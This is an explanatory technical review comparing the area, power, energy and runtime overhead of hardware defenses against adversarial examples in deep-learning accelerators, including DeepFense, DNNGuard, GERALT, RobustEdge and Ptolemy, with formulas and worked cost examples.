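# The area, power and runtime cost of adversarial defenses in FPGA and ASIC deep-learning accelerators

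## What is an adversarial defense in an accelerator, and how is its cost measured?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a neural network give a wrong answer. An accelerator is a chip, or a circuit configured on a chip, that runs neural networks faster and with less energy than a general-purpose processor. Engineers have proposed defending accelerators with added circuits that either flag adversarial examples as they arrive or disturb the calculation so that the alteration stops working. Such a circuit takes up chip area and draws power, and it often slows down every answer, including answers to unaltered inputs. The cost of the defense is the difference in area, power and runtime between the defended accelerator and the same accelerator without the defense, called the baseline.

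Adversarial attacks predate deep-learning accelerators. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the earliest known work on them to 1988 and the first demonstrations against spam filters to 2004. In 2013, two research groups independently found an effective way to compute the alteration to an input from a network's gradients, and many later attacks refine that method.

### Attacks, attackers and defenses

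Take an image classifier. Write *x* for an image, a list of *n* pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and *C(x)* for the class that the network assigns to it. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ such that

$$C(x+\delta) \neq C(x), \qquad \lVert \delta \rVert_p \le \varepsilon, \qquad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n .$$

The attacker's budget ε limits the size of the change δ, and *p* sets how that size is measured. With *p* = 2 it is the Euclidean length of δ, with *p* = ∞ the largest change to any single pixel, and with *p* = 0 the number of pixels changed. *DNNShield* (Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) instead defines the problem as finding the smallest δ that produces a specific wrong class chosen by the attacker.

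The attacker finds δ by computing how the network's error changes with each pixel. The Fast Gradient Sign Method takes one step in the direction that raises the error. Projected Gradient Descent takes many steps and brings the image back within the budget after each one. Some attacks continue after the network's answer has become wrong, until it assigns the wrong class a very high probability. Samavatian and colleagues show one such image whose changes are still invisible to the naked eye. These high-confidence examples are difficult for any defense that works by adding small errors, because a small error is no longer enough to change the wrong answer.

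The budget ε is more a mathematical convenience than a real limit on attackers. *Ptolemy* (Gan, Qiu and colleagues, 2020) counts a visible sticker on a stop sign as an adversarial attack if it makes the network classify the sign as a yield sign, and it also includes accidental distortions such as sensor noise.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the whole network, including its weights. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the answers, but NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A black-box attacker can also build a substitute network, attack that, and reuse the result on the real target. An adaptive attacker knows the defense and designs the attack to defeat it, for instance by adding the detector's score to the quantity the attack minimizes.

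The term "white-box" is used inconsistently. NIST counts adaptive attacks among white-box attacks, whereas Gan and colleagues treat knowledge of the network and knowledge of the defense separately. A hardware paper that reports success against "white-box attacks" may therefore have tested an attacker who knew every weight in the network but nothing about the proposed circuit.

A defense can detect an adversarial input, so that the application can reject it or hand it to a person, or it can try to recover the correct class despite the perturbation. Correction is more useful when it works, but Samavatian and colleagues argue that detection is more practical. They reason that a disturbance large enough to change the network's output on a high-confidence adversarial example usually does not restore the correct class, but the change itself reveals that the input is adversarial. NIST cites work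 showing that detecting adversarial examples is as difficult as building a defense in the first place. The two positions are compatible, since the first rests on detection rates against particular attacks and the second concerns the problem in general, but the second is a reason not to assume that detection is easier.

The other response is to train a more robust model. In adversarial training, the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network their correct labels. This takes a lot of computation before the chip is used, and the trained network usually loses some accuracy on normal inputs. But as long as the network stays the same size, the accelerator performs the same number of operations and needs no new circuits, so the hardware overhead is zero. This makes adversarial training a strong alternative to every circuit discussed in this literature. Gan and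 colleagues counter that retraining requires access to the training data and doesn't alert the application to an attack during inference.

A detector's detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of normal inputs it flags by mistake. The false positive rate matters as much as the detection rate, because even a rate of 5% produces an average of 1.5 false alarms a second on normal video at 30 frames a second. For defenses that correct rather than detect, the usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack.

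### The accelerator, and where a defense attaches

Nearly all the work in an image-classifying network is multiply-accumulate (MAC), an operation that multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum. In VGG-11, a typical image classifier, the layers built from this operation hold more than 99% of the weights and account for more than 99% of the operations, according to *A Survey of FPGA-Based Neural Network Inference Accelerator* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2017). An accelerator is therefore mainly a large array of MAC units working in parallel.

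Supplying the MAC array with data is harder than building it. Each MAC needs three reads from memory (a weight, an input value and the running sum) and one write. *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives figures for AlexNet, an older image classifier that needs 724 million MACs per image. If every read and write went to off-chip memory, one image would require nearly 3 billion accesses, each using about a hundred times the energy of an access to a small on-chip memory. Keeping data on the chip and reusing it can cut off-chip accesses to 61 million in the best case. So besides the MAC array, an accelerator has on-chip memory, a connection to off-chip memory, and a controller that schedules the work. Gan and colleagues' baseline accelerator is small but typical, with 400 MAC units in a 20 by 20 grid running at 250 MHz, 1.5 megabytes of on-chip memory, standard off-chip memory,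 and a microcontroller to schedule the work.

Data enter the accelerator from off-chip memory, pass through the array layer by layer, and leave as a list of scores, one per class. Designers have added defenses all along this route, and a defense's position largely determines what kind of overhead to expect.

A defense can filter the image at the input. Feature squeezing, for example, runs the network on simplified copies of the image and compares the results. It needs hardly any new circuitry, but Samavatian and colleagues estimate that it takes at least four times as long as the baseline because it uses three or more copies. A designer can also replace the multipliers inside the MAC units with deliberately inexact ones, or place a small comparator beside each unit to record which products are large. Any such addition is repeated hundreds or thousands of times across the array, so it has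 to be tiny. A defense can also monitor the intermediate values that pass between layers, which takes little arithmetic but can require a great deal of extra memory. Finally, it can compare the output scores from two runs of the network. The comparison needs only a trivial circuit, but the second run adds substantial computation.

The last place is the power supply. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025) explain in their review, *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, that the current a circuit draws depends on the data it is processing. Attackers use this to read secrets out of a chip, and a defender can use it to detect an input that is making the chip behave oddly. Such a monitor need not change the MAC array.

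Model theft through side channels, which Lee and colleagues survey, and attacks on off-chip memory are different threats, and defenses against them have their own overhead. Designers counter the memory attacks with encryption. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) attributes an increase of nearly 30% in memory traffic to one established protection scheme.

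### Area and resources

How a defense's size is measured depends on the kind of chip. An ASIC has circuits fixed at manufacture, and its size is measured in square millimetres. Interpreting that area requires knowing the manufacturing process, because the same circuit is smaller in newer processes. Eyeriss, a research accelerator that *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* uses as its example of good reporting, occupies 12.25 mm² in a 65-nanometre process, or 0.073 mm² for each of its 168 multipliers.

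An FPGA is a chip whose circuits the user configures after manufacture from a fixed stock of parts. Lookup tables (LUTs) implement small logic functions, flip-flops store single bits, memory blocks (BRAM) hold larger amounts of data, and multiplier blocks (DSPs) do the arithmetic. A defense has a separate count for each type of part. These counts can't be added into one number, and a design fits only if the device has enough of every part. A defense that adds only 1% to the lookup tables still won't fit if it needs more memory blocks than the device has left.

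Percentages cause more confusion than the units do, because some papers give the overhead relative to the baseline design and others give the share of the whole device. *FINN-Tro* (2026), a study of malicious circuits in FPGA accelerators, reports the LUT use of two ordinary undefended accelerators. A network that reads handwritten digits uses 25.83% of the available LUTs, and a larger one that classifies small colour photographs uses 47.87%. A defense that takes 5% of the device's LUTs would add 19% to the LUT count of the first accelerator and 10% to that of the second.

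On ASICs the gap can be far wider. *DataGuard* (2026), which concerns private training, not adversarial examples, adds a 0.003 mm² noise generator to each accelerator on Google's TPUv3 and reports an overhead of 0.0008%, because the whole chip measures about 650 mm². The detection hardware of Gan and colleagues adds 0.08 mm², which is 5.2% of their small baseline. The same area would be roughly 0.01% of a TPUv3, but that figure would be misleading because a defense attached to every MAC unit has to grow with the array.

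### Power, time and energy

A chip draws static power whenever it is switched on and dynamic power when its circuits switch. A defense that is idle most of the time adds mainly to static power. The measured power also depends on whether off-chip memory accesses are included. *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* recommends reporting off-chip traffic as well as chip power, because a chip containing only multipliers would show very low power while all its memory accesses happened elsewhere.

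Runtime is measured by latency, the time from an input's arrival to its answer, and throughput, the number of inputs processed per second. A system that collects 100 frames from a camera running at 30 frames a second and processes them together may have excellent throughput, but the first frame waits more than three seconds. A detector on its own circuits can examine one image while the MAC array starts on the next, so each verdict comes later but throughput stays the same. A defense that uses the array for a second run increases latency and lowers throughput.

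Guo and colleagues give a formula that helps to see where lost speed comes from. In slightly changed notation,

$$\text{throughput} = \frac{f \times M \times \eta}{W},$$

where *f* is the clock frequency, *M* the number of computing units, η the average share of them that is busy, and *W* the number of operations per input. Running the network twice doubles *W*. Logic inserted into the slowest path of a MAC unit can force a lower *f*, and on a chip of fixed size the area given to a defense leaves less room for *M*. Dropping weights reduces *W*, but the leftover work is irregular and may leave units idle, which reduces η.

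For a battery or an electricity bill the measure that counts is energy per inference, meaning per input processed. When the accelerator handles one input at a time, it is

$$E = P \times t,$$

average power times running time. (If several inputs are in progress at once, divide power by throughput instead.) Some authors also report the energy-delay product, *E* × *t*, which penalizes slowness a second time.

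An invented example shows why power figures need running times next to them. Suppose that a defense raises an accelerator's power by 4% and doubles its running time:

| | Baseline | With defense | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 5.00 W | 5.20 W | 1.04 |
| Running time per input | 10 ms | 20 ms | 2.00 |
| Energy per input | 50 mJ | 104 mJ | 2.08 |
| Energy-delay product | 0.50 mJ·s | 2.08 mJ·s | 4.16 |

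A paper could truthfully report a 4% power overhead for this design, even though the accelerator would complete half as many inferences per battery charge.

In the FPGA prototype built by Samavatian and colleagues, the defense raises combined static and dynamic power from 6.288 to 6.548 watts, about 4%, and increases running time to 1.53 times the baseline on one network and twice the baseline on another. If the chip draws that power throughout, each image uses about 1.6 times the baseline energy on the first network and 2.1 times on the second.

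Running time alone can also understate a defense's cost. One variant of the detector by Gan and colleagues adds only 2.1% to the running time of AlexNet but 16% to its energy, because the detector runs while the MAC array computes the next layer. This overlap saves time, but the detector's work still uses energy. Energy can also rise by less than running time. *BARE-AI* (2026), a monitor against attacks that flip bits in the hardware (another separate threat), adds 10.21% to the running time on average and roughly 3% to the energy. This implies that average power falls, presumably because much of the chip is nearly idle during the added time.

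## What does it cost to run a second network that detects attacks?

The oldest hardware approach adds one or more neural networks, called detectors, beside the classifier. A detector takes the same image as input, or values the classifier has already computed from it, and predicts whether the image is adversarial. Detectors use the same multiply-accumulate operations as the classifier, so in principle the accelerator needs no new kind of circuit, but it must perform many more of them.

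Suppose that the classifier takes *W* operations per image and the detector takes *D*. Suppose also that *S* of these operations are common to both, so that the chip can perform them once. Relative to the baseline, the amount of computation is then

$$\frac{W + D - S}{W} = 1 + \frac{D - S}{W}.$$

A detector that is as large as the classifier and shares nothing with it doubles the computation per image. Chen and Ray (2023) give about the same figure in *GERALT* for a detection network added naively. A single accelerator that runs the two networks in turn takes twice as long per image, while adding a second accelerator of the same size keeps the original speed but doubles the area. Energy per image roughly doubles in both cases.

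### Copies of the classifier as detectors

Rouhani, Samragh and colleagues (2017), in *DeepFense*, took the expensive version of this idea and built a tool to fit as much of it as possible onto an FPGA. They call the protected classifier the victim and the detectors defenders. Most of the defenders start as full copies of the victim, weights included. For each copy the designer picks one layer as a checkpoint and scales that layer's output, a list of numbers *f(x)*, to length 1. The copy then goes through further training, with this term added to the usual training loss:

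$$\gamma\Big[\lVert C^{y}-f(x)\rVert_2^2-\sum_{i\neq y}\lVert C^{i}-f(x)\rVert_2^2+\sum_i\big(\lVert C^{i}\rVert_2-1\big)^2\Big]$$

Here *y* is the correct class, *Cⁱ* is a trainable center for class *i*, and γ is a weight of 0.01. The first part pulls each image towards the center of its own class and the second pushes it away from the other centers. The third keeps every center's length near 1, because otherwise the second part could push the centers to infinity.

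After this training, normal images form tight clusters around the centers, and most adversarial images fall between them. The defender flags an image that lies too far from the center of the class the victim assigned to it. The designer sets the permitted distance through a "security parameter", which is roughly the share of normal images allowed to fall outside that distance. Training uses only normal images and doesn't modify the victim, so the victim's accuracy stays the same. The designer uses adversarial examples only afterwards, to estimate how reliable each defender's alarms are.

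Identical defenders would all fail on the same attack, so Rouhani and colleagues train the second defender on normal images shifted away from their centers in the first. The third defender learns from images shifted against the second, and so on. A change that fools one defender then tends to fail on the next, so an attacker has to find a larger change that fools them all. Another kind of defender needs fewer resources and examines the image itself. It tries to rebuild the image from a small dictionary of pixel patches typical of the predicted class, and flags the image if the result is poor.

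The table below gives the results for a network that classifies handwritten digits under an adaptive version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest input change that causes a misclassification. The computation column is an estimate that assumes each defender runs nearly the whole network, as it must when the checkpoint is the second-to-last layer.

| Defenders | Computation relative to the victim alone | Attacks stopped (parameter 1%) | False positives | Attacks stopped (parameter 5%) | False positives |
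|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 2x | 43% | 2.9% | 46% | 6.9% |
| 2 | about 3x | 53% | 4.4% | 63% | 11.2% |
| 4 | about 5x | 64% | 6.1% | 69% | 16.2% |
| 8 | about 9x | 65% | 7.8% | 81% | 21.9% |
| 16 | about 17x | 66% | 8.4% | 84% | 27.6% |

Adding defenders quickly brings diminishing returns. At the 1% setting, going from four to sixteen defenders more than triples the computation but stops only two more attacks in every hundred. The extra defenders help more at the 5% setting, but with sixteen of them the system rejects more than a quarter of all normal digits. Even so, the defenders stop more attacks than three software defenses that Rouhani and colleagues tested against the same kind of attack, none of which stopped more than 1% of attempts.

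The false positives also show that the sixteen defenders mostly make their mistakes on the same images. If each wrongly flagged 2.9% of normal images independently of the others, together they would flag about 38%, far more than the measured 8.4%. This overlap means fewer false alarms for the user, but it also suggests that the defenders differ from each other less than their number implies.

### Fitting the copies onto an FPGA

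On an FPGA the number of defenders becomes a budgeting problem. Rouhani and colleagues found that multiplier blocks and memory blocks run out first. Their tool therefore looks for the number of defenders, *N*<sub>def</sub>, and the number of processing units per defender, *N*<sub>PU</sub>, that give the most protection while satisfying three conditions:

$$T_{\text{def}} \le T_u,\qquad N_{\text{def}}\,N_{\text{PU}}\,\text{DSP}_{\text{PU}} \le R_u,$$

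$$N_{\text{PU}}\Big[\max_i \text{size}(W^i)+\max_i\big(|X^i|+|X^{i+1}|\big)\Big] \le M_u .$$

The user sets the limits on the right, which are *T*<sub>u</sub> for the running time of the slowest defender, *R*<sub>u</sub> for multiplier blocks and *M*<sub>u</sub> for memory. DSP<sub>PU</sub> is the number of multiplier blocks in one processing unit. The bracket in the memory condition is the space for the largest layer's weights plus the largest combined input and output of any single layer. The patch-dictionary defender has a fixed size and running time for a given application, so the tool subtracts its share from the budget beforehand.

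Under the multiplier condition, if *R*<sub>u</sub> is fixed, doubling the number of defenders halves the processing units available to each. Each defender then runs more slowly, so the time limit restricts how many the designer can add. The memory condition looks optimistic because it omits *N*<sub>def</sub>. Omitting it is right if the defenders take turns in the same memory, but defenders that run at the same time each need room for their own weights.

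A defender's checkpoint can output thousands of numbers, and comparing all of them with the class centers would take time and memory. Rouhani and colleagues compress the output with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and they add this compression to the defender as one more layer. For the digit network, this leaves ten numbers to compare.

On a network that reads house numbers from 32 by 32 pixel photographs, a large FPGA (a Xilinx UltraScale board running at 150 MHz) ran eight defenders in parallel at 1,400 images a second. An embedded ARM processor matched that speed only when running one defender. Going from one defender to eight raised the area under the curve (AUC) from 0.76 to 0.96. AUC summarizes the trade-off between detection rate and false positive rate, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These figures assume attackers who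 knew the victim network but not the defenders, so the adaptive results in the table are a harder test.

Rouhani and colleagues report energy efficiency in images per second per watt, with one defender of each kind. Compared with the processor of a Jetson TX2, an embedded computing board, a small Zynq FPGA was 6.2 times better and the UltraScale 31.7 times better. Against the same board with its graphics processor switched on, the factors were 2.74 and 41.5. These last two are hard to reconcile with the corresponding factors for an older board, the Jetson TK1, which were 9 and 45.7. The Zynq results imply that the TX2 is about 3.3 times as efficient as the TK1, but the UltraScale results imply only 1.1 times. Averaging over several networks may explain part of the gap. The FPGA power figures are also estimates from the design software.

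Each of these ratios compares one defended system with another, so none is an overhead in the sense of the previous section. Rouhani and colleagues do not report the victim's speed or power draw when it runs alone on the same FPGA. The best available estimate of the overhead therefore comes from counting operations, which gives at least double the baseline for one defender and about nine times the baseline for eight. The FPGA performs these operations more efficiently than an embedded processor would, but it doesn't reduce their number. The networks are also tiny by current standards, and eight copies of a modern image classifier would require far more computation.

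### Sharing one array between two networks

A designer can avoid slowing the classifier down by giving the detector its own accelerator. But one accelerator will often sit idle while the other is overloaded, and the two have to exchange data through slower shared memory. *DNNGuard* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2020) proposed a single accelerator that splits its resources between the two networks as needed, with a general-purpose processor core on the same chip.

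They built on two open designs, the RISC-V processor and NVDLA, a configurable accelerator for neural networks. According to NVDLA's documentation, a managing processor normally sets up a layer and starts it, the hardware signals when it has finished, and the processor sets up the next one. This exchange can be slow. *Bare-Metal RISC-V + NVDLA SoC for Efficient Deep Learning Inference* (2025) attributes significant software overhead in earlier RISC-V and NVDLA systems to their Linux drivers. A detector makes this worse because it adds a second stream of layers that must stay synchronized with the first.

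*DNNGuard* changes several parts of the accelerator, starting with the array of processing elements (PEs), which are MAC units with their own local storage and control. A small switch at each PE's input selects data from either the classifier or the detector, and another at the output sends the result to that network's running sum. Routing logic keeps the two networks' data apart. These additions let the chip assign any PE to either network.

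Ordinary accelerators fix in advance which on-chip memory holds inputs and which holds outputs, so the classifier's intermediate values have to be copied before a detector can read them. *DNNGuard* splits the memory into many banks and regroups them while the chip is running, which lets the detector read those values in place. Each bank has four status registers that record whether it is empty or full and whether writing or reading has finished. These registers prevent the detector from reading a bank before the classifier has finished writing to it.

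Some detectors also need calculations that a MAC array cannot do well. The accelerator sends these to the processor core through an event queue, and the core returns the result to a scheduler inside the accelerator. The compiler uses new configuration, data-movement and control instructions to set how the scheduler divides the chip. To choose the division, the compiler searches over PE counts and memory sizes and picks the combination with the lowest estimated running time.

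Across six classifiers and three detection networks, Wang and colleagues report an average speed-up of 1.42 times. The comparison design was a large NVDLA for the classifier plus a small NVDLA for the detector, and the shared accelerator had the same total number of PEs and the same amount of on-chip memory. So the speed-up comes from using the same parts better. Flexible allocation of the parts improved performance by 18.4% and faster data exchange improved it by 32.1%. (Multiplied together, those two would give 1.56 rather than 1.42, so the gains probably overlap or come from separate comparisons.)

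A speed-up of 1.42 means that the shared design takes about 70% as long as the two separate accelerators. Both designs include the PEs and memory of the small accelerator, which an undefended chip would not have or could use for the classifier, so the speed-up does not show that the defense makes a chip faster. The scheduler and the mechanisms for sharing memory and PEs account for about 9.9% of the power. If that is a share of the whole chip's power, they add 11% to the power used by the rest of the chip. Neither percentage includes the detector's own multiplications and memory accesses, which make up most of the overhead of a second network.

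How much sharing helps also depends on the size of the array. In *DNNGuard*, arrays of 64 to 256 PEs were busy nearly all the time, but performance did not grow in proportion as the number of PEs rose to 2,048. Off-chip memory bandwidth was one limit, particularly for AlexNet and VGG-16, whose last layers contain huge numbers of weights. A detector that runs on otherwise idle PEs adds little runtime, unless it has many weights of its own and the classifier is already using all the memory bandwidth.

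Wang and several of the same co-authors later extended the design to sparse networks in sDNNGuard, as Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe.

### Computing the early layers once

*DNNGuard* divides the hardware between two networks but still runs both in full. Chen and Ray reduce the number of operations. They started from feature squeezing, which runs the large classifier repeatedly, and replaced the repeated runs with three small detection networks. The classifier uses the small networks' intermediate results and skips its own early layers. In the formula at the start of this section, their design reduces *D* and increases *S*.

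One network's intermediate values rarely fit another network. Chen and Ray tested ways of connecting two networks on 51,839 images of 43 kinds of traffic sign, with AlexNet as the classifier and SqueezeNet, which has about a fiftieth of AlexNet's weights, as the detector. AlexNet alone classified 93.63% of the images correctly. When they resized SqueezeNet's intermediate values to fit, accuracy dropped to between 32.57% and 76.57%. Changing SqueezeNet's structure so that its output had the right size worked much better, and accuracy was 94.70% when its fifth block was connected to AlexNet's last convolutional layer. With a larger pair, ResNet-18 feeding ResNet-50, accuracy rose from 96.05% to 96.37%.

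So sharing does not have to reduce accuracy, at least on traffic signs. However, it changes the classifier by removing most of AlexNet's convolutional layers and making the remaining ones work on features from a different network. Anyone who has already tested and certified a classifier would have to do so again, whereas Rouhani and colleagues' defender networks leave the victim classifier unchanged.

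The hardware, on a Xilinx VCU118 board, runs as a two-stage pipeline. The detection networks write the values at the connection point into a "reuse buffer", and the classifier's remaining layers read them from there while the detection networks continue working. A pipeline runs only as fast as its slowest stage, so Chen and Ray balanced the two by assigning 63 of the 64 groups of PEs to detection and the shared early layers, and one to the classifier's remaining layers.

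The resulting design was more than three times as fast as standard accelerators such as Eyeriss. One of the comparison modes ran the full classifier three times in sequence to classify the input and check whether it was an attack. If the threefold speed-up is measured against that mode, the total time is about that of one run, so the detector would add almost no running time. However, Chen and Ray don't report this comparison with an undefended classifier, and the same speed-up over a different baseline would imply a different overhead. The safest conclusion is that sharing early layers can recover most of the time that naive feature squeezing wastes.

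The reuse buffer and the pipeline need extra on-chip memory for intermediate values, but the chip no longer has to hold most of the large classifier's weights. The remaining weights fit on the chip, so it accesses off-chip memory less often, which saves energy.

The modified detector caught 94.8% of adversarial images, and its accuracy was 0.5% higher than ordinary feature squeezing. It was tested against only one attack, DeepFool, which searches for a very small change to an image that alters the network's answer. Because the test covered a single attack and no false positive rate was reported, the speed figures are more informative than the detection rate.

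An alternative to adding a detector is to choose a classifier whose structure resists attacks better. Automated searches can find such structures, but the resulting networks have many parallel branches and run slowly on ordinary accelerators. *NASGuard* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) presents an accelerator that spreads the branches across the array and fetches their data in advance. It ran these networks 1.74 times as fast as the baseline accelerator on average, which recovers some of the speed lost by choosing a robust network. It is less clear whether the robustness justifies the remaining overhead. *On Adversarial Robustness* compared searched and hand-designed networks without adversarial training and found the searched ones more robust only on small datasets and simple tasks, while the hand-designed ones did better on larger datasets and harder tasks.

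### Detector size and the timing of the verdict

A detector's result is useful only if it arrives before the application acts on the classifier's answer. If the classifier takes time *T*<sub>c</sub> and the detector *T*<sub>d</sub>, running them one after the other delays the checked answer to *T*<sub>c</sub> + *T*<sub>d</sub>. Running them in parallel reduces the delay to the larger of the two, provided that neither slows the other down. This is why the scheduler in *DNNGuard* gives the detector enough of the array to finish before the classifier. *DeepFense* can only partly overlap the two, because its defenders compare the image with the center or dictionary of the class the classifier predicted. The defenders that are copies of the classifier can run in parallel with it, but their final check has to wait for its prediction, and the patch dictionary can't start until then.

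A detector that doesn't depend on the classifier can run first and stop adversarial images from reaching it. In *RobustEdge*, Moitra, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2023) designed one for a camera or phone that sends its images to a classifier in the cloud. The detector takes up about 12 kilobytes, or roughly 6,000 16-bit weights. They train it layer by layer so that the average size of a layer's output is low for normal images and high for adversarial ones. The added hardware is an adder and register that total each layer's output, and logic that compares the totals with stored thresholds.

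The thresholds also let the detector stop early. In Moitra and colleagues' example, the first layer accepts any image whose value is below the 62nd percentile for normal images and rejects any image above the 97th, so only about 35% of normal images go on to the second layer. Stopping early cut detection energy by 66%. On a simulated 45-nanometre chip, the detector used a twenty-fifth of the energy of earlier detectors, which attach to the classifier and so need it to run as well.

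The detector's small size weakens detection and leads to false alarms. The AUC was above 0.9 for attacks that use the classifier's gradients, but Moitra and colleagues claim only that it was above 0.7 for attacks that don't. The first threshold alone rejects about 3% of normal images by design.

Moitra and colleagues also report that detecting attacks on the device instead of in the cloud makes the combined device-and-cloud system more than 166 times as energy-efficient. Most of the benefit comes from not transmitting the rejected images. Normal images still have to go to the cloud, so the figure is of little use for estimating the energy savings for a camera that rarely sees an attack.

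The same arithmetic applies on a single chip. Let *E*<sub>c</sub> and *E*<sub>d</sub> be the energy per image of the classifier and the detector, and let *q* be the share of images that the detector rejects. Running the detector first uses

$$E = E_d + (1-q)\,E_c$$

per image on average. If the detector uses a tenth of the classifier's energy and rejects 1% of images, the total is 1.09 times the baseline, compared with 1.10 if the classifier ran on every image regardless. Blocking the classifier saves almost nothing in normal use, and every accepted image waits an extra *T*<sub>d</sub> for its answer. Halving the size of the detector would save about five times as much energy as the blocking does.

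## What does it cost to check which neurons an input activates?

A chip can detect adversarial images by inspecting the values that the classifier already computes, instead of running a second network. An adversarial image ends up in the wrong class, so it should produce different intermediate values from a normal image of that class. Comparing these values takes little arithmetic, but there are so many that storing them can take a lot of memory. Gan and colleagues calculate that storing every product from the MAC units would increase memory use by a factor of 9 to 420. Much of the engineering in their *Ptolemy* design goes into avoiding this increase.

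### From important neurons to a similarity score

In *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019) introduced the idea of identifying the neurons that contribute most to a network's answer for a given input. A neuron here is a single value in a layer's input or output. They borrowed the idea from software engineering, where developers record which parts of a program run for a given input. They found that normal images of one class rely on similar neurons, while an adversarial image reaches the same class partly through other neurons.

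*Ptolemy* finds these important neurons by working backwards from the output. The last layer has only one, the neuron for the predicted class. Its score is a sum of products, each an input value times a weight. The method sorts the products by size and keeps the fewest whose sum reaches a chosen share θ of the score. The inputs to those products are the important neurons of the layer before. The method repeats this for each of them until it reaches the first layer. In a convolutional layer, an output depends only on its receptive field, a region of the input, so the method sorts only the products from that region.

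Gan and colleagues illustrate this with a layer of five inputs, in which the important output is 0.46 and θ is 0.6. The weights come from Gan and colleagues' conference slides:

| Input neuron | Value | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.21 |
| Sum | | | 0.46 |

The selected products must sum to at least 0.6 × 0.46 = 0.276. The largest, 0.21, is too small alone, but adding the next largest brings the sum to 0.30. The method therefore marks neurons 4 and 5 as important and records the layer as the bits 00011. Neuron 5 has the smallest value of the five but contributes the most because its weight is large.

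The bits from all layers together form the image's activation path, *P(x)*. Before the chip goes into use, the designer computes the paths of correctly classified training images and merges those of each class *c* into a class path *P<sub>c</sub>*. A bit in the class path is 1 if that neuron was important for at least one of the images. After about 100 images the class path hardly changes any more. When a new image arrives and the network assigns it to class *c*, the chip computes the similarity

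$$S=\frac{\lVert P(x)\ \&\ P_c\rVert_1}{\lVert P(x)\rVert_1},$$

which is the share of the image's important neurons that also belong to the class path. If the class path for the layer above were 01010, only neuron 4 would match and *S* would be 0.5. The formula divides by the size of the image's own path because the class path merges many images and is far larger.

A random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, uses the similarity to classify the input as adversarial or benign. Gan and colleagues use 100 trees, which need about 2,000 operations on AlexNet. The microcontroller already on the chip can run them in microseconds, so nearly all the overhead comes from extracting the path.

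The method depends on classes having distinct paths. In AlexNet, the paths for ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes overlapped by 36.2% on average. The overlap was 61.2% in ResNet18 for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, probably because several of them, such as cats and dogs, look alike.

### Three choices that set the overhead

With θ at 0.9, extracting the path increases the number of operations in AlexNet by up to 30%. The increase is no larger because the method sorts products only for important neurons, which make up fewer than 5% of the total. But running time grows far more than the operation count, because a MAC array performs hundreds of multiplications at once and sorting is much less parallel. The extraction also can't begin until the network has finished. Gan and colleagues let the designer change three things to reduce this overhead.

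The type of threshold affects how much computation and memory the check needs. The method described above uses a cumulative threshold, which requires sorting. An absolute threshold φ marks every product larger than a fixed number. In the example, φ = 0.085 would select the same two neurons. A comparator beside each MAC unit can check each product as it appears and store a single bit, so the chip avoids the sorting and most of the memory. However, φ doesn't adjust to the size of the output.

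Another choice is the direction. In forward extraction, the chip picks the neurons with the largest values in a layer's output as soon as that layer is finished, without waiting for the final answer. This is a cruder test of importance. In the example it would rank neuron 5 last. Its advantage is that the extraction hardware can work on one layer while the MAC array computes the next. Let *t<sub>i</sub>* be the time for computing layer *i* of *L* layers and *e<sub>i</sub>* the time for extracting its important neurons. Then the total times are roughly

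$$T_{\text{backward}}=\sum_{i=1}^{L}t_i+\sum_{i=1}^{L}e_i,\qquad T_{\text{forward}}=t_1+\sum_{i=1}^{L-1}\max(t_{i+1},e_i)+e_L .$$

Suppose that a network has four layers, each taking 10 ms, so it runs in 40 ms without a defense. If extraction takes 4 ms per layer, the backward method needs 56 ms and the forward method 44 ms. If extraction takes 20 ms per layer, the backward method needs 120 ms. The forward method needs 90 ms, because each extraction now takes longer than the layer it overlaps with. Both methods do the same extraction work, so the overlap saves no energy.

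The designer can also extract the path from only some layers, usually the last few, because these influence the answer more.

Gan and colleagues combined these options into four variants, all of which inspect every layer. They simulated the variants with AlexNet on ImageNet and ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. The figures are totals relative to the undefended accelerator.

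| Variant | Direction | Threshold | AlexNet time | AlexNet energy | ResNet18 time | ResNet18 energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BwCu | backward | cumulative | 12.3x | 7.7x | 195.4x | 105.9x |
| Hybrid | backward | absolute in the first half of the network, cumulative in the second | 1.7x | 1.4x | 47.3x | 36.1x |
| BwAb | backward | absolute | 1.2x | 1.1x | 3.2x | 2.0x |
| FwAb | forward | absolute | 1.02x | 1.16x | 2.1x | about 2.0x |

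*Ptolemy* reports a running-time overhead "as low as 2%", which its fastest variant achieves on AlexNet. The same variant more than doubles the running time of ResNet18, and the variant with the most precise paths takes 195 times as long as the undefended network. Gan and colleagues attribute ResNet18's higher overhead to its greater depth and higher density of important neurons. In the formula, *e<sub>i</sub>* exceeds *t*<sub>*i*+1</sub> in many layers, so most of the extraction time adds to the running time.

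The choice of threshold affects cost the most. On AlexNet, switching from cumulative to absolute thresholds cuts the running time from 12.3x to 1.2x, and switching to forward extraction then removes nearly all of the remaining overhead. Forward and backward extraction use about the same energy. (The "about 2.0x" in the last row is inferred from Gan and colleagues' statement that forward extraction saves no significant energy over BwAb.) The variants also differ in average power, calculated as energy divided by time. On AlexNet, BwCu draws only about 63% of the baseline's average power because most of the MAC array is idle during sorting, while FwAb draws about 14% more than the baseline. A chip already at its thermal limit might therefore have to slow down to run FwAb, losing some of the time that the overlap saves.

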